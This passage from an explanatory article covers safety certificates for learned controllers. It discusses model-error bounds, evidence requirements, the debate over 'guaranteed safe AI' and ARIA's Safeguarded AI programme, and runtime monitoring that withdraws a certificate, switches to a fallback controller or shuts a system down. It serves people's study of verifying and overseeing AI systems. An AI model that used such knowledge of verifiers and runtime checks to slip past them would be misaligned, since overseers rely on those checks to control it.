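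Their bound requires a known kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are related, and a limit on how much the function can vary under that kernel. It also requires a known limit on the measurement noise. Skovbekk and colleagues derive the constants in the bound, and point out that the guarantee does not strictly hold when the constants are chosen ad hoc, as they were in many earlier studies.

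A simpler smoothness assumption shows the danger of underestimating how fast the wear probability rises with load. Suppose the probability is at most 0.11 at the logged load, and the engineer assumes that it rises by at most 0.05 per extra unit of load. The engineer can then prove that the limit of 15 holds up to 0.43 units above the logged load. If the true rise is 0.1 per unit, the wear probability there can reach 0.153, and the engineer could not detect the mistake from the log.

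Many engineers instead learn the dynamics with a neural network and add a bounded disturbance to cover its errors. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, estimate the size of the disturbance from data kept out of training. They use the same error range in every state and let an opponent choose the worst error within it. If the controller can reach an unsafe state under these conditions, they calculate which starting states are still safe.

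Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, let the error range vary with the state and the command. They train several networks on the same data and set the range to a multiple of the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. Their theorem guarantees safety if the true error stays within this range in every state. But they call the range heuristic and choose the multiple themselves. They test the method on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot.

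Conformal prediction, described earlier, does not require smoothness. For a 5 percent error rate, Zhu and colleagues need at least 19 past comparisons for which the model's true error is known. They find the largest amount by which the true error exceeded its predicted size, then add that amount to the predicted size for the new comparison. The new comparison must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all the comparisons, old and new, were equally likely to occur in any order.

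The same method can bound a controller's performance directly, without first bounding the model's error. In *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024) predict how far a car will drift from its planned path during a lane change when its steering or motors are faulty. They generated lane changes on 403 real road segments from Braunschweig, Germany, but simulated the driving, so any guarantee applies to the simulated vehicle. The simulation also left out measurement noise and delays.

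All these methods have trouble when the controller visits states that the data did not cover, but not all of them give a warning:

| Error bound | Main assumption | Where the data run out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence set on transitions | independent samples of every state and action | there is no bound for an untried action |
| Gaussian process | known limits on smoothness and noise | the bound widens, but is wrong if the smoothness limit is |
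| Fixed disturbance range | errors elsewhere are no larger than in the test data | the range stays the same even if the errors grow |
| Disagreement between networks | the true error stays within a multiple of the disagreement | the networks can agree on the same wrong prediction |
| Conformal prediction | new cases arise in the same way as old ones | the stated error rate no longer applies |

Retraining changes which states the controller visits, so an engineer who retrains should check whether the new controller still operates in states the data cover, even if the world model hasn't changed.

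### How much evidence a decision needs

A controller's own records may not show why it performs badly. Zhu and colleagues study planners that choose actions using a world model. They divide a planner's loss, compared with the best policy, into the part that would remain if the same planner had a perfect model and the part that comes from errors in the model.

For example, suppose an untried action would save 2, the model predicts no saving, and the planner looks only one step ahead. If the saving comes immediately, the planner would have found it with a correct model, so the model's error explains the miss. If the saving comes a step later, the planner would have missed it even with a correct model. The records are the same in both cases because the planner never tried the action.

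Zhu and colleagues prove that no amount of such passive data can separate the two causes. For a total loss of $c$, any estimate of the planner's share has a worst-case average error of at least $c/2$, and deciding which of the two caused the whole loss is no better than tossing a coin. This holds even when the model is exactly right about every action the planner takes. In 400 simulated pairs of worlds that differed only in one untried action, passive data identified the cause 50.25 percent of the time, and targeted tests identified it 100 percent of the time.

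The engineer therefore has to test actions that the controller doesn't take, or estimate their effects from other evidence. The engineer can still measure the controller's own cost, which is enough to check whether it meets a limit. The theorem matters when the controller misses the limit and the engineer must decide whether to improve the training or the model.

The accuracy the model needs depends on the decision. If a machine failure cost 21 instead of 100, always repairing would have an expected cost of 16.97 from Worn, compared with 17.07 for never repairing. Lowering the failure probability from 0.20 to 0.19 reduces the expected cost of never repairing to 16.94 and reverses the ranking.

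Zhu and colleagues follow a model's suggestion only if its predicted benefit exceeds a bound on the error, and otherwise collect more data. In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, this rule reduced harmful decisions from 5.10 to 0.30 percent. They also tested a calibrated version with a language model that had to call software tools correctly. On average over three benchmarks, the language model succeeded on 63 percent of tasks without the world model, 51 percent when it always followed the world model, and 92 percent with the rule.

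The evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. Zhu and colleagues prove that distinguishing an advantage of $c\gamma$ from a disadvantage of the same size, with an error probability of at most $\delta$, takes at least

$$n\ge\frac{(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{16\gamma^2}$$

samples, where $c$ sets the scale. With $\delta=0.05$, this is about 67 for $\gamma=0.05$ and 6,600 for $\gamma=0.005$. Their sufficient number of samples has the same inverse-square form, and in simulations the measured exponent was 2.014. Similarly, if the trained controller's margin were half as large, measuring its cost by Hoeffding's inequality would take 27,000 runs instead of 6,700. Excluding an event that never occurs is an exception, since halving the permitted probability only doubles the number of steps.

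Ariq and Ahmad's study shows that a good ranking can fall far short of a proof. Their learned models ranked the controllers for the simulated cheetah and walker well, as described earlier. Ariq and Ahmad also tried to certify the best controller in a group using a few audits. In each audit, they ran two controllers from the same starting conditions in the original simulator, which stood in for the real world, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

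Eight audits per comparison were enough to certify 13.2 percent of decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker. The confidence intervals had to hold for every pair of controllers and after every audit. For a group of eight controllers at 95 percent confidence, the formula gives a margin of error 1.56 times the largest possible error in the model's predicted difference. The intervals contained the true difference in more than 99.7 percent of cases, so they were wider than necessary.

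Ariq and Ahmad started both controllers from the same conditions, hoping that the model's errors for the two would be similar and cancel. But the correlations between these errors were only 0.007 and 0.090, because the controllers soon took the simulated robots into different states.

They also continued training ten controllers per task inside the fixed model. One cheetah controller's return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 in the original simulator, while the model's predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. A certificate based on the model's score would not have detected this drop.

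The study is a preprint on two tasks, and its groups of controllers overlap, so other tasks could give different percentages. But the width of the intervals follows from the formula and would be a problem on any task with so few audits.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing the safety of advanced AI systems in general on certificates relative to a world model. The approach combines the world model with a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves either that the system meets the specification in the model or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The paper argues that tests alone are insufficient because they can miss failures and because conditions change. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to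 them.

The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building one by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally proven to be consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

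Critics object that the world model is the weakest part. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time identifying specific threats. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such methods will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

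One way to handle errors in the world model is to include the uncertainty in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. If a specification is proven to hold in the model for $n$ steps, it holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, this bound is about 95 percent for 50 steps but only about 37 percent for 1,000.

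The same idea works for expected cost. Suppose that, whenever the model is wrong, the machine moves to a state from which the expected cost is at most 100. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this adds at most 0.89 to the trained controller's cost, so the total is at most 14.80, which is still within the limit. To show with 95 percent confidence that $\epsilon$ is at most 0.001, the model must run for about 3,000 steps without an error under the conditions in which the controller will operate.

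*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, argues that a model has to be sound, meaning that every claim it contains is true, but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that only gives an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be sound without predicting the temperature. The paper also argues that engineers can often ignore fine detail. Google DeepMind's table tennis robot learned in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to win matches against people, but the simulation had no proven error bound.

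Soundness is the right requirement, but it can make the limit of 15 impossible to guarantee. A model set that allows the machine's transition probabilities to differ by 0.05 in total variation may well be sound, but no controller can meet the limit for every model in it. Narrowing the set requires data or knowledge of the machine, and the critics doubt that either will be available for systems as complex as an economy.

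Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is less convincing, because making one plan succeed requires predicting what follows from that plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to check a model that is good enough for the AI system.

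Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Even testing the machine by measuring its cost in 6,700 runs relies on the assumption that future runs will resemble the measured ones. But testing requires much weaker assumptions about how the machine works, so it is the better choice when runs are cheap and failures are tolerable. The case for a world model is strongest when observing enough failures is impractical or unacceptable.

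Another disagreement is about which systems will need verification. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one defender argues that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need a method that works for every existing system, but concedes that older systems could remain vulnerable for some time. Designing for verifiability helps with machines and software, but much less with the people who interact with them. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them, which again loosens the bound.

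The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme, originally led by Dalrymple, that is based on the proposal. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA also broadened the programme from controllers of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

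In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, updated its goals. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million originally meant for adapting AI models now funds tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She thinks timely international agreement on verifying powerful AI systems before use has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity avoids some of the critics' objection, because a program's code is already a nearly exact description of what it will do. ARIA gave different reasons for the change, citing the speed of AI progress and the faster feedback in information technology. Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind proofs as AI makes the proofs easier to produce. The two sides therefore largely agree on where the difficulty lies, but disagree on whether data and expert review can overcome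 it for complex physical and social systems.

### When to withdraw the certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues and the later defence both recommend checking the world model's assumptions while the system is running. If an assumption fails, the system should switch to a more cautious controller or shut down.

The operator should withdraw the certificate at once if a Normal machine fails without wearing first, because the model treats this as impossible. The same applies if a failure costs 300 instead of 100, or if a sensor detects a state that the model doesn't include. A costly run doesn't necessarily justify withdrawal. For example, a run can cost 82.9 if the worn machine fails after the controller lets it continue, but the model predicts that this will sometimes happen.

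No single observation can show that the wear probability is too high. A test with a 5 percent error rate doesn't work if the engineer repeats it after every step, because it will eventually give a false alarm. A running score avoids this. The score starts at 1, and the engineer multiplies it after each step in Normal by

$$\frac{0.15}{0.10}=1.5\ \text{if the machine wears},\qquad\frac{0.85}{0.90}=0.944\ \text{if it does not}$$

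If the wear probability is 0.10, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the wear probability is 0.15 from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 250 steps in Normal.

A long healthy period would delay the alarm, because the score keeps shrinking. After 1,000 steps at a wear probability of 0.10, the score is typically around 0.00002 and would take about 900 steps at 0.15 to return to 1. The engineer can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this reset, false alarms will eventually happen, but with an alarm level of 10,000 they are at least 10,000 steps apart on average. A rise to 0.15 triggers the alarm after about 750 steps.

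The right response to a prediction error depends on where the error bound came from. If the proof requires every error to stay within a fixed disturbance range, as in the work of Gupta and Hwang, a single larger error disproves the assumption. A conformal bound with a 5 percent error rate permits some larger errors. If these are independent, 100 predictions would include 11 or more of them only about 1 percent of the time, so seeing 11 would be a good reason to withdraw the certificate.

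Errors reveal a problem only after it has begun. Schubert and colleagues point out that a car may be unable to recover once it has left its planned path, so they predict the deviation before choosing a manoeuvre. Operators can also withdraw the certificate when the controller enters states that the data did not cover, such as a load above the logged range, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The system must still be able to reach safety when the alarm sounds. The later defence of guaranteed safe AI describes letting an advanced controller act only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead. This also answers Dickson's objection that guarantees will cover only short periods, provided that the simpler controller works and the model is accurate over those steps.

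The simpler controller needs its own certificate, and it has to suit the way the original assumption failed. If the machine's wear probability rises to 0.15, the operator can switch to always repairing, which still meets the limit. Switching helps much less against sudden failures, because always repairing breaks the limit when the probability of a sudden failure exceeds 0.0024. Even when the cause is wear, certifying the new controller could take a long time. It meets the limit only up to a wear probability of 0.159. If 15 percent of observed steps end in wear, it takes about 19,700 steps to show by Hoeffding's inequality that the probability is below 0.159.
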